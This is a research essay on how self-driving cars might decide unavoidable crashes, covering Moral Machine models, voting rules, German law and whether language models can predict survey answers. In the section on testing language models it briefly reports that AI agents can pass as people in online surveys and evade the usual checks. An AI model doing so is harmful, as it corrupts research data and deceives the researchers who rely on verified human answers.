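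A more promising approach is to ask about values specific to traffic. In van den Berg and colleagues' 2022 paper, six statements about animal welfare were about three times as good as general care and fairness at predicting how often people ate meat substitutes (0.23 against 0.07). Nobody seems to have written a similar set for crashes, but it could include statements such as "Drivers owe children more protection than adults" and "People who cross on red accept the risk". People's answers would supply some of the missing premises without asking anyone to choose a victim.

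But if people agree with both statements, an engineer still won't know which should decide the case of the boy and the adult. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that researchers need methods in which people weigh their values against each other in a specific situation. Researchers could, for example, have people make many choices between concrete cases and estimate from those choices how much each consideration counts.

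## Learning principles from choices and combining them by vote

Once engineers have estimated from people's choices how much each consideration counts, they can predict what people would say about a crash that no survey covered.

### Estimating one person's weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried this on the Moral Machine's data. They replaced the website's characters with 18 more abstract features that characters can share, such as female, old or doctor. Each person has a weight for every feature. The value *u* of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it saves. By the same kind of formula that Sütfeld and colleagues used for their driving simulator, the probability that the person chooses outcome 1 over outcome 0 is

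P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀)).

Weights on features, unlike the simulator's separate value for each obstacle, can also apply to a victim who never appeared in the survey, as long as the features describe her.

A visitor who finished one session gave 13 answers, which is too few to estimate 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that members of a group resemble each other. They model each person's weights as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose average is the "group norm". The estimate for a new person starts at the norm and moves only as far as her answers justify. The model also includes correlations between weights, so if people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, an answer about an infant shifts both estimates.

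Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to the first eight answers from groups of 4 to 128 people and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the groups grew, because each person's answers helped to estimate everyone else's weights. A model that treated each person separately didn't improve. The researchers plot the accuracies but give no percentages.

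In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, people also took longer to answer when the model gave each option a probability close to 50%. So the model's probabilities seem to indicate which dilemmas people find hard. But the accuracy test treated randomly chosen respondents as one group, so it doesn't show that people in the same country are similar enough for a country to be the right group.

### A small difference that reverses the verdict

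Suppose that in country A, youth has a weight of 0.8 and lawful crossing a weight of 0.6. If a car must hit either a boy crossing on red or an adult crossing on green, the boy's advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and respondents spare him with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55. In country B, lawful crossing has the same weight but youth has a weight of only 0.4, so the boy's advantage is −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.45.

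A relativistic car would therefore spare the boy in A and the adult in B, although people in both countries favour the young. If both pedestrians were crossing on green, respondents would spare the boy 69% of the time in A and 60% in B.

Both majorities are narrow. Researchers would need about 380 independent answers to this exact dilemma to distinguish 55% from an even split. The model can require fewer because it is also fitted to answers about other dilemmas, but only if the weights add up in this way.

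Careless answers shrink all the weights, just as they shrink the Moral Machine's effects. Suppose people in country C agree with those in A but answer so inconsistently that both estimated weights are half as large, 0.4 for youth and 0.3 for lawful crossing. The car should still spare the boy there, even though youth has the same weight as in country B, because the choice depends on how the weight of youth compares with the other weights in the same country.

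### What simple models miss

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, tested whether the weights add together. They used about 12.5 million Moral Machine answers in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several simple models and a neural network, a statistical model that can combine information in ways nobody specified in advance. Each model learned from 80% of the answers and predicted the rest.

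| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| All characters have the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve | 76.3% |
| The same, with six features for the type of comparison | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The researchers found the six extra features by looking for dilemmas in which the network did much better than the model with penalties. In one dilemma, which is close to the case of the boy and the adult, a car is heading for a boy crossing on red and can save him only by swerving into an old man crossing on green. Respondents spared the boy 65% of the time. The network predicted 66%, but the model with penalties predicted 35%, because the penalties for the red signal and the swerve outweighed the boy's youth.

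Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people care less about signals and lanes when age is the main difference between the victims. They added a feature for such comparisons and five more for the website's other contrasts, such as humans against animals. This raised accuracy to 77.1%, almost as high as the network's, and engineers can still read the weights. The calculation for countries A and B could fail in the same way as the earlier model, because lawful crossing might have a weight of 0.6 in most dilemmas but a much lower one when a child is involved.

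In a longer paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) repeated the process four times on 15.2 million answers, until the simple model and the network were each right 76.8% of the time. They noticed that people excuse children for crossing on red, but less when an adult crosses with them. A new experiment on Mechanical Turk largely confirmed this, as three of the four expected differences were statistically significant. The calculation would therefore need to be different for a boy crossing on red with his father than for a boy crossing on red alone.

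Counting the answers to each dilemma, without using a model, can give badly wrong results. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let it kill the people. In 44 very similar dilemmas, 11.3% to 25.5% did. Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise, but chance alone couldn't produce it if 649 people had answered independently. An automated script or a recording fault seems more likely. A car that followed the raw count would kill four people to save four pets. The network, which had learned from the similar dilemmas, predicted that 16.8% of people would choose this.

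### What the remaining errors mean for a car

The final simple model predicts 23% of individual answers incorrectly, largely because people disagree about the same dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that someone who knew the most common answer to every dilemma in the larger dataset would still predict only 80.4% of the answers correctly, which is 3.6 percentage points better than the model.

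The number of majority verdicts the model must get wrong to fall 3.6 points short depends on how evenly people split on those dilemmas. Suppose 55% of people would spare the boy and the model predicts that they would spare the adult. It is then right about 45% of them instead of 55%, which lowers its accuracy on that dilemma by only ten points. If all its mistakes were on dilemmas this close, a 3.6-point shortfall would mean the wrong verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 12% if they were all on dilemmas that split 65 to 35.

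These percentages are probably too high, and the true shortfall is probably smaller, because the researchers calculated the ceiling from the same answers that it predicts. For example, a dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable. A more useful test for engineers would set aside whole dilemmas that many people had answered and count how often the model picked the majority's choice.

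Engineers would also have to run this test separately in each country, because Agrawal and colleagues pooled answers from all over the world. The network outperformed the simple models only on very large datasets, and its performance levelled off above about 100,000 answers. A country with 101 respondents supplies only about 1,300 answers. Engineers could take the features that the network helped to find worldwide and estimate only their weights from that country's answers, but they would miss any feature that matters only there.

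### Letting the models vote

Once researchers have a model of each person, they still have to combine the models into one decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that does this in four steps.

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, about 14 per person.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** Each person gets a weight for each of 23 features, including the number of victims of each type, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. The computer looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.
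3. **Summarise the models.** The system averages everyone's weights to get a single set.
4. **Choose the winner.** In a crash, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

Different voting rules can elect different winners from the same votes when there are three or more outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in their system. They assume that each outcome has a fixed average score, and that each voter's score differs from it by random noise that is independent across outcomes and has the same spread for each. The outcome with the highest average score then wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an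 outcome for rising in a voter's ranking. Most common voting rules meet these conditions.

They also prove that under two of these rules, removing a losing outcome doesn't change the winner. For example, if braking in the lane wins, it still wins when swerving left turns out to be impossible.

Both proofs apply to imaginary voters who share the same underlying weights and differ only by chance. In a real country, some people consistently put children first and others the law. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the car will choose what these people would elect. That depends on how well the average in step 3 represents them.

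Noothigattu and colleagues checked this on 3,000 test cases. The average weights gave the same outcome as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of cases with ten. They could not check whether the real users would have voted like their models. With 14 answers per person and 23 features, many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's answers perfectly. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, 20 features and 30 answers each, a vote among the learned models produced the right winner only 74.6% of the time.

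Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few and recommend Kim and colleagues' shared distribution as a remedy. Asking more questions also helps. In a related project for a food charity in Pittsburgh, many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that the choice of features is contentious, since weights on gender or profession could build prejudice into a car.

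### Averages and headcounts

Averaging people's weights can produce a different decision from counting their votes. Suppose three people consider the boy crossing on red and the adult crossing on green.

| | Weight of youth | Weight of lawful crossing | Boy's advantage | Chance of choosing the boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Clara | 2.1 | 0.5 | +1.6 | 83% |
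| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 58% |

If each person votes for the side they lean towards, the adult wins two votes to one. If the car averages their weights, the boy wins, because Clara prefers youth so strongly. A relativist of Pölzler's kind should count votes, since Pölzler's definition depends on what most people believe, not on how strongly they believe it.

The 98.2% agreement doesn't show that such conflicts are rare. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated the vote by drawing each ballot at random from a voter's model, so Anna would vote for the boy 45% of the time. The boy then receives 58% of the ballots in this example, or about 60% with the slightly different probability curve they use. This example would therefore count as agreement between averaging and the vote in their test, even though two of the three people lean towards the adult.

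Clara's weight may be large because she answers more consistently, not because she cares more. If Anna cares deeply about the law but clicks carelessly, averaging will reduce her influence.

Kim and colleagues' model rules out such conflicts because it assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, as many people lie above the average as below it, so the average always favours the same outcome as the majority. The two can differ only when the distribution is lopsided, for example because a few people have very strong views. Researchers would have to check whether it is lopsided in each country.

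Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters' weights because a car can't run millions of models in a split second. A car could instead run the models of a random sample of 1,000 voters, which would estimate the majority's share of the vote to within about three percentage points. Scoring two outcomes on 23 features for each voter takes about 46,000 multiplications, which a car's computer can do in well under a millisecond.

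A headcount needs good models of individuals, and the shared distribution can distort them. Suppose the group norm favours the adult by 0.2, but Dana's eight answers suggest that she favours the boy by 0.3. If the model weights her answers at 30% and the norm at 70%, her estimated advantage for the boy is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.05, and the headcount wrongly includes her in the majority. With many people like Dana, a closely divided country would look nearly unanimous. Asking each person more questions would reduce the problem, because the model would rely less on the norm.

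### Countries as voters

A September 2026 paper, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, addresses which options a society should accept at all and leaves the final choice among them for later. Each voter rates every option and states which are acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to reject an option: too few voters accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

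In one of the paper's experiments, the voters are 137 countries. The researchers estimated 24 weights for each country from its Moral Machine answers, using a logistic choice rule like the one above. The options are policies for a car, each a set of 24 random weights. They held 60 elections with 100 policies each, and every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted.

The rules for choosing acceptable policies gave very different results. When a policy needed the support of half the countries, an average of 27 policies per election passed even though at least one country rejected them and there was an alternative that every country accepted. In all 60 elections, a rule designed only to protect minorities let through policies that most countries rejected. A rule that combined all three reasons for rejection left only policies that every country accepted.

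This unanimity is evidence that countries have similar weights. In the strictest version, each country accepted only its 20 favourite policies out of 100, so 137 countries with unrelated weights would almost never have agreed on one. The unanimity also fits the Moral Machine's finding that countries differ mostly in the strength of their preferences and rarely in their direction.

But a country could accept a policy without agreeing with it much. No government or citizen took part, and the researchers decided what counted as acceptance. Most random policies are so bad that, by a rough calculation, one can be among a country's 20 favourites while matching its weights on only about 55% of random dilemmas. In the other half of the elections, a country accepted a policy if it matched the country's opinion on more than half of the dilemmas about which that opinion was strong. All 137 countries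 could therefore accept a policy that many of them think gives the wrong answer about the boy and the adult.

### Minorities within a country

Treating each country as one voter also hides disagreement among its people. The same paper reports 60 elections that used the weights of 301 individuals from a survey about kidney patients. The options were 100 imaginary patients, and no election had a patient whom all 301 people accepted. In 37 of the elections, the half-support rule let through at least one patient whom a united minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of the blocking power. This never happened in the elections between countries. The two experiments differ in subject and in how the researchers defined acceptance, but the contrast suggests that combining people into countries hides much of their disagreement.

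Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how averaging affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups whose members all share their group's weights, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. It always wins a smaller share of these disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups' views diverge. By their formulas, a minority of 30% wins about 28% of the disputed cases if the groups agree on two thirds of all cases, and about 13% if they agree on only one sixth.

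Counting votes, the method that suits a relativist, is worse for this minority than averaging, which gives it at least some influence. When votes are counted, the minority loses every disputed case. Feffer and colleagues reach the same result for a method that takes the median of each weight instead of the average.

Averaging also rewards people who misstate their views. In the three-person example, Anna could save the adult by claiming to give lawful crossing a weight of 2, which would raise its average to about 1.07, above the average for youth. A majority can do this more effectively. Feffer and colleagues prove that it can always report false weights that bring the average exactly to its true preference. Once neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. The proof assumes that people state their weights directly and know roughly what others will say,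 which wasn't true of Moral Machine users. That could change if a government announced that a survey would set the rules for cars.

One remedy is to pick a citizen at random and follow her weights. Nobody then has a reason to lie about their weights, and a minority of 30% has its weights followed 30% of the time on average. Feffer and colleagues report the objection that this leaves too much to chance, especially for major decisions.

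Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, propose voting rules that give minorities a proportional share of influence without a lottery. Under ordinary majority voting, if the same 51% of voters agree on every decision, they decide everything. The proposed rules take earlier decisions into account, so that a group of 30% that always agrees gets an outcome that at least one of its members supports in at least three of every ten decisions. A car would need a rule that works without knowing future decisions, and one of these rules does. When the researchers used models of different countries' preferences as voters on Moral Machine dilemmas, the proportional rules produced much fairer results than a single worldwide model, unless the countries already had very similar preferences.

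Under such a rule, whether a car spared a boy crossing on red could depend on who had won the vote in a crash across town the week before, and all the cars in a country would need to share a record of past crashes. A veto over policies avoids both problems because people use it before any car is on the road. Under the basic minority-protection rule in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, 30% of voters acting together could block the 30 policies they liked least out of 100. The cars would then follow one of the remaining policies in every crash.

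A relativistic car, however, has to follow the majority, so it can't make such concessions to a minority. A government might still want these concessions, because the minority shares the same roads. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting method alone can reconcile groups with conflicting values, and they recommend giving people ways to debate their differences. If the debate changed people's minds, researchers would have to estimate the weights again.

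## Language models as substitutes for survey respondents

Polling every society about crashes is expensive, and surveys of general values can't replace the polls. Some researchers have tried the cheaper method of asking a language model to answer as a country's inhabitants would. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a vast amount of text how to answer what people type. If Peruvians have written enough about children, traffic and fairness, a model might be able to predict how they would judge the case of the boy and the adult.

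Replacing survey respondents with language models could bring large savings. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used a university's computers to put about 34.6 million survey questions to simulated Europeans, nearly as many as the choices people made in the Moral Machine. People may get bored after 13 dilemmas, but engineers could give a model many more, with any speed, distance or number of pedestrians. Wang also cites research in which OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted effects in 70 American survey experiments.

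If a car were to follow the majority's moral views in each country, a language model's predictions would have to identify correctly which option most people there prefer, even for crashes that no survey has covered.

### A verdict is not a prediction

An engineer can ask a model what the car should do, or what share of Peruvians would say the car should save the boy. The model's own answer to the first question is useful to the relativist only if it happens to match what Peruvians believe. But a model could give answers that most Peruvians reject and still predict well what Peruvians would say, just as a pollster can predict an election without sharing the voters' views.

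*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models separately what is morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide. The answers differed. The study collected no human answers, so it can't show whether the models accurately predicted what people would do.

### What the models themselves decide

Most research that puts Moral Machine dilemmas to language models measures their own verdicts. This work began with *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended it to 52 models. Most models had to choose between two written outcomes in 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers calculated the same nine effects (AMCEs) for each model as for the human respondents, and measured how far apart the two sets were:

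D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where *m* is a model's effect and *h* the human one.

The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for downloadable ones. A program that chose by coin toss would have nine effects of zero and a distance of about 1.1, so the typical downloadable model did no better than chance. Even GPT-4's distance corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 per effect, which is as large as the whole range between countries in the effect of youth.

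Many models favoured the same side as people, but much more strongly. This can change which side is spared when two considerations conflict. Most versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had an effect of about 0.8 for obeying the signal and 0.2 for youth. If the effects are additive and the lane is ignored, GPT-4o would spare the boy crossing on red 50 + 10 − 40 = 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 57% for the Moral Machine's respondents.

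Updating a model could also reverse its choices. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians rather than passengers about 15% of the time, and a later version did so about 85% of the time. A car that relied on this model would have switched from usually sparing passengers to usually sparing pedestrians, without any change in public opinion.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that larger ones were closer to the human effects, but that the improvement with size was slow. The distance from the human effects is about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Nearly all of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, and Takemoto compared them only with the worldwide averages.

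#### The same dilemmas in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, came closer to comparing countries. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. To discourage refusals, they began each answer for the model with wording like "the car should save". They then compared six of the models' preferences in each language with those of people in the countries where it is spoken, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.45 (opposite on all six).

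Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama, came within a distance of 0.6 of human preferences, which is a typical error of about 24 percentage points per preference. By the Moral Machine's worldwide figures, choosing by coin flip would give a distance of about 0.5, though it would be useless to an engineer. The worst model in the study, GPT-4o Mini, may be more useful than its score suggests. It scored badly mainly because it gave nearly the same answer every time. For example, it always saved humans over pets, and most people would also save the humans. The distance grows when a model is too one-sided, but a relativist needs to know how often the model picks the side most people reject.

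The language of a question is also a poor proxy for a country. A question in Spanish could be about a car in Spain or Mexico, and Jin and colleagues had no way to distinguish dialects. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found that models' preferences varied between languages and sometimes differed strongly from people's.

#### Verdicts that depend on training

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, showed that a developer can easily change a model's answers. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on solutions to economic games that maximise a player's own payoff, and another on solutions that also count what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then posed a dilemma that set the lives of a car's passengers against those of pedestrians. Both copies gave answers in favour of saving more lives.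 When family members were in the car, the self-interested copy's answers showed less willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them, while the other copy's answers did not change. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently favoured other people over itself.

None of the training examples was about cars. A car that followed a model's own verdicts would therefore be at least partly following the model developer's choices about training. This is close to the "moral colonialism" that Pölzler feared from manufacturers.

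### Predicting what people would say

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 sets of human answers, including the Moral Machine's, in *SimBench* and asked 45 models to predict how each group had answered. The prompt described the group, and the assistant-type models estimated what percentage of it would choose each option. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models matched human surveys much better when they gave a whole distribution than when they gave one answer at a time, which supports asking for percentages.

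SimBench scores a prediction by comparing its error with the error of assuming that people split evenly:

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / average error of an even split).

For a question with two answers, the error is the gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than always predicting an even split averages 0. Suppose the even split is off by 20 points on average. If 60% of people would save the boy and a model predicts 80%, it scores 0 even though it correctly predicts what the majority would do. If 51% would save him and the model predicts 49%, it gets the majority wrong but scores 90. So this score also doesn't quite measure what a relativist needs.

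The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Claude's average error was about 19 percentage points. If its error were that large on a dilemma with two answers, surveying roughly five randomly chosen people would be equally accurate. Asking the model repeatedly wouldn't help, because that removes only random variation from its answers.

Hu and colleagues found that language models predicted ordinary opinions better than choices in moral dilemmas. Their benchmark, SimBench, includes 500 Moral Machine dilemmas, but they tested these only with a prompt that described a user of the website. The full SimBench collection also contains the answers by country, but the scored tests of specific groups use five other surveys. The results therefore don't show whether a model can predict how the majority's choices in Japan differ from those in Mexico. In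 the five surveys, models generally predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than those of the whole population, especially for groups defined by religious practice. These tests may overstate the problem because the researchers picked the questions on which groups differed most.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. The training improved predictions by up to 40 points when people largely agreed, but made them worse when people were divided. For a question with two answers, the point they report where training starts to make predictions worse corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Opinion on the case of the boy and the adult is probably split much more evenly.

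#### Newer models

Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, but they haven't clearly improved at imitating survey respondents. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) used 15 social science studies to compare Chiron, a model trained specifically to imitate human answers, with general-purpose models that included Claude Opus 5.5. Chiron's average error in predicting the spread of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. The three most advanced general-purpose models distorted the results more than a smaller model without any special training. In one study, each of these three gave the same answer for every simulated person in the same condition.

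*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found a similar loss of variety, with all nine models it tested leaving out answers that real Europeans gave. Specialised training looks more promising than waiting for the next general model. But nobody seems to have published a test of Chiron or the strongest late-2026 models on Moral Machine answers from individual countries.

#### Does the model know the country?

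*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models by telling them to answer as, for instance, a Japanese person, a woman or a conservative. It compared the results with the matching Moral Machine respondents. GPT-4o's distance from the human effects was 0.72 with Eastern nationalities and 0.84 with Western ones. With no assigned identity, its distance from the effects for all respondents was 0.85, so assigning a nationality helped a little at most.

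Politics had a much larger effect on GPT-4o's answers than on people's. When the model answered as a progressive, it favoured people of lower social status, but progressive respondents, like every other group, favoured those of higher status. The model may have been reproducing what people commonly say about progressives.

Wang's study suggests that something similar happens with countries. He described 685 real respondents from each of 30 European countries to two small models, using up to 20 facts such as age, education and politics, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones on 42 questions. When the description included only age and gender, the models' ranking of countries was unrelated to the real one (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and the name alone worked equally well. Further details about the person did not consistently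 improve the results. The models seem to have made the same assumption about everybody in a country.

Wang made more accurate predictions with a simpler method that used no language model, estimating each country's average answer from the averages of its neighbours. The typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the better language model. Larger models would probably narrow this gap, since Wang's had only seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But anyone who proposes a language model for a poorly surveyed country should first show that it predicts more accurately than the neighbours' average.

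The format of the question also mattered. When no words explained which end of the scale meant agreement, the models often ranked countries backwards. The correlation was −0.82 for the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

### Have the models already read the answers?

The Moral Machine's results have been public since 2018, and many articles describe them. If someone asks about China, a language model trained on those articles can repeat the finding that people in Eastern countries care less about sparing the young. Its answer would match the survey, but the match would not be evidence that the model can predict anything new.

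Takemoto thinks memorisation is unlikely to explain his results, because he generated new combinations of characters that were almost certainly not in the models' training text. This rules out a model that memorised individual dilemmas, but not one that learned the general findings, since nine numbers are enough to give a plausible answer to every combination. Hu and colleagues have better arguments against memorisation. Much of their data is stored in specialised files that models aren't normally trained on, and even on American opinion surveys, which are the most likely to be in the training text, the best models scored only about 60. So the models can't have simply memorised the answers, though they may still have learned something from published summaries.

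The Moral Machine's volunteers may not represent their countries. A language model's agreement with their answers would therefore be weak evidence that it can predict a country's views, even if it had not been trained on text about the experiment. This matters most in countries where the volunteers were few or unusual, which are also the countries where a manufacturer would most like to avoid running a survey.

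### A test that could settle it

A fair test of whether language models can predict survey answers needs new dilemmas and new respondents. Researchers could write 50 dilemmas unlike the Moral Machine's, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, and record the models' predictions before collecting any human answers. They could then survey representative samples in perhaps 20 countries, including several that have rarely been surveyed. If 1,000 people in each country judged 20 dilemmas each, every dilemma would get about 400 answers per country, enough to identify a 55% majority.

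Researchers should mainly report how often a language model picks the majority's side, with a separate figure for close dilemmas. They should compare its accuracy with that of the neighbours' average and of a statistical model fitted to older choices. If the language model is right 85% of the time and the neighbours' average 88%, engineers don't need the language model. The human answers should come from interviews or panels that verify their members. Wang cites evidence that AI agents can now pass as people in online surveys and evade the usual checks, so a test that used unverified answers might compare one model with another.

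A model that passed would still need regular retesting. Its training text ends on a certain date, so its answers may not reflect a change of opinion after a widely reported crash, and only a new survey of people would reveal the mistake. Hu and colleagues also warn against relying on simulations when errors could cause harm. They add that replacing people with models could deprive marginalised groups of a chance to influence decisions that affect them.

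Models could be more useful as an addition to surveys than as a replacement for them. Wang describes research by Park and colleagues in which models received interviews with people, or their earlier survey answers, and predicted their other answers. The predictions matched people's answers 82% to 86% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. A government could interview 1,000 citizens at length, have a model predict their views on thousands of crashes, and then ask the same citizens about a few of those crashes to check the predictions.

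## Germany: official rules that conflict with the survey answers

German officials did not survey the public when they decided whether a self-driving car may take age into account in an accident. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a panel of experts, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), to write ethical guidelines for the cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge on the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its 14 members, 13 men and one woman, included professors of law and philosophy, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a federation of consumer organisations.

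The commission held five full meetings, and a working group under the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf dealt with unavoidable harm. Members tried out automated cars and questioned outside experts on ethics, data protection and engineering. In their account of this work, they mention no survey or hearing for ordinary citizens. They published 20 rules in June 2017, and the German cabinet adopted a plan to put the results into practice, according to Traffic Technology Today.

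### Rules 7 and 9

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. If a car can avoid injuring a person only by hitting a dog, it should hit the dog. Rule 9 strictly forbids distinguishing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another and bars people who create risks on the road from sacrificing people who had no part in creating them. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

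The ban on offsetting is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries, and the commission's members did not fully agree about them. The commission relied on a 2006 ruling in which the Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to instruments. But the commission also saw a difference between a plane full of known passengers and a program written before anyone knows who will be in the crash. It compared such a program to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

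Suppose a car must hit either five people or one, and a road user has no idea which of the six she will be. Her chance of dying is five in six if the car hits the five and one in six if it hits the one, so she has a selfish reason to want the larger group saved. The commission's condition was that the programming must lower every road user's risk equally. Someone who usually walks alone would gain less than someone who walks with her family, so even a program that saves the larger group may not strictly meet this condition. A program that favours children clearly fails it, because a 75-year-old already knows that it would only raise her risk.

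The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different when all of them are already in danger, but its members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

### What became law

Parliament wrote part of rule 9 into law in July 2021. The provision is in section 1e of Germany's much-amended Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). Every autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not "provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics", in Kirchmair's translation (*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, 2023).

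The Library of Congress's English summary (2021) lists age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, but the provision itself gives no examples. Age is an obvious case, given the commission's rule. It is less clear whether crossing on red is a personal characteristic, and Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the law leaves this open. Lütge sat on the commission.

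Parliament did not adopt the ban on offsetting or require cars to save the larger group. Kirchmair objects that this leaves the decision to manufacturers. A 2022 decree added a rule that cars in Germany may not give the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than that of the people inside. It came after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

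The European Union adopted very similar rules for fully automated vehicles in August 2022, including the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. A car designed to follow local values therefore couldn't give youth more weight in France than in Germany, even if surveys showed that the French cared more about it.

In the case of the boy crossing on red and the adult crossing on green, the German provision bars the car from considering the boy's age. The car then kills him if it stays on course or favours people who obey the signal, and he has a chance of surviving only if it chooses by lottery.

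A United Nations regulation is more specific. It covers lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but can ask a human to take over. As Hölzer (2025) explains in *Enter Technico*, it permits swerving only if this is at least as safe as braking, causes no collision with another road user and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car under that regulation wouldn't be allowed to swerve into the adult to save the boy.

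### Where the rules and the surveys disagree

Rule 7 agrees with the strongest preference in the Moral Machine, which was for saving humans over pets. The ban on using age conflicts with the preference for saving the young, which appeared in all 130 countries, including Germany. Most drivers in Bergmann and colleagues' German simulator study also spared the child. But participants in neither study could choose to treat young and old equally. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most of their American and British respondents chose it. If Germans are similar, the ban may match what most of them believe.

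The disagreement about whether cars should save more lives is harder to explain away, because most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted this even when they could tell the car to ignore the number of lives. German lawyers mostly reject such a rule because they read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on offsetting lives against one another. Kirchmair notes that the constitutions of Austria and several other countries have no such explicit guarantee, so the German position may not suit those countries.

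### Are official rules evidence of what Germans believe?

The official rules can't replace the survey as a record of what Germans believe. A minister picked the commission's 14 members for their expertise, and they debated the rules together, so their agreement doesn't count as 14 independent answers. If 14 randomly chosen Germans had separately rejected any use of age, an engineer could be 95% confident that more than 80% of the country agreed with them.

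The people who wrote Germany's rules argued largely from the constitution. If the constitution forbids weighing victims by age, they would have banned it whatever most Germans thought, so the ban is weak evidence of what the public believes.

Parliament answers to the voters, so its laws should be somewhat better evidence of what the public wants than the commission's rules. But it passed the government's draft almost unchanged, and the act also covers radio links, data storage and the duties of remote supervisors. Few people probably chose their representative because of a clause about unavoidable accidents. Lawmakers also have to respect the constitution, as the commission did.

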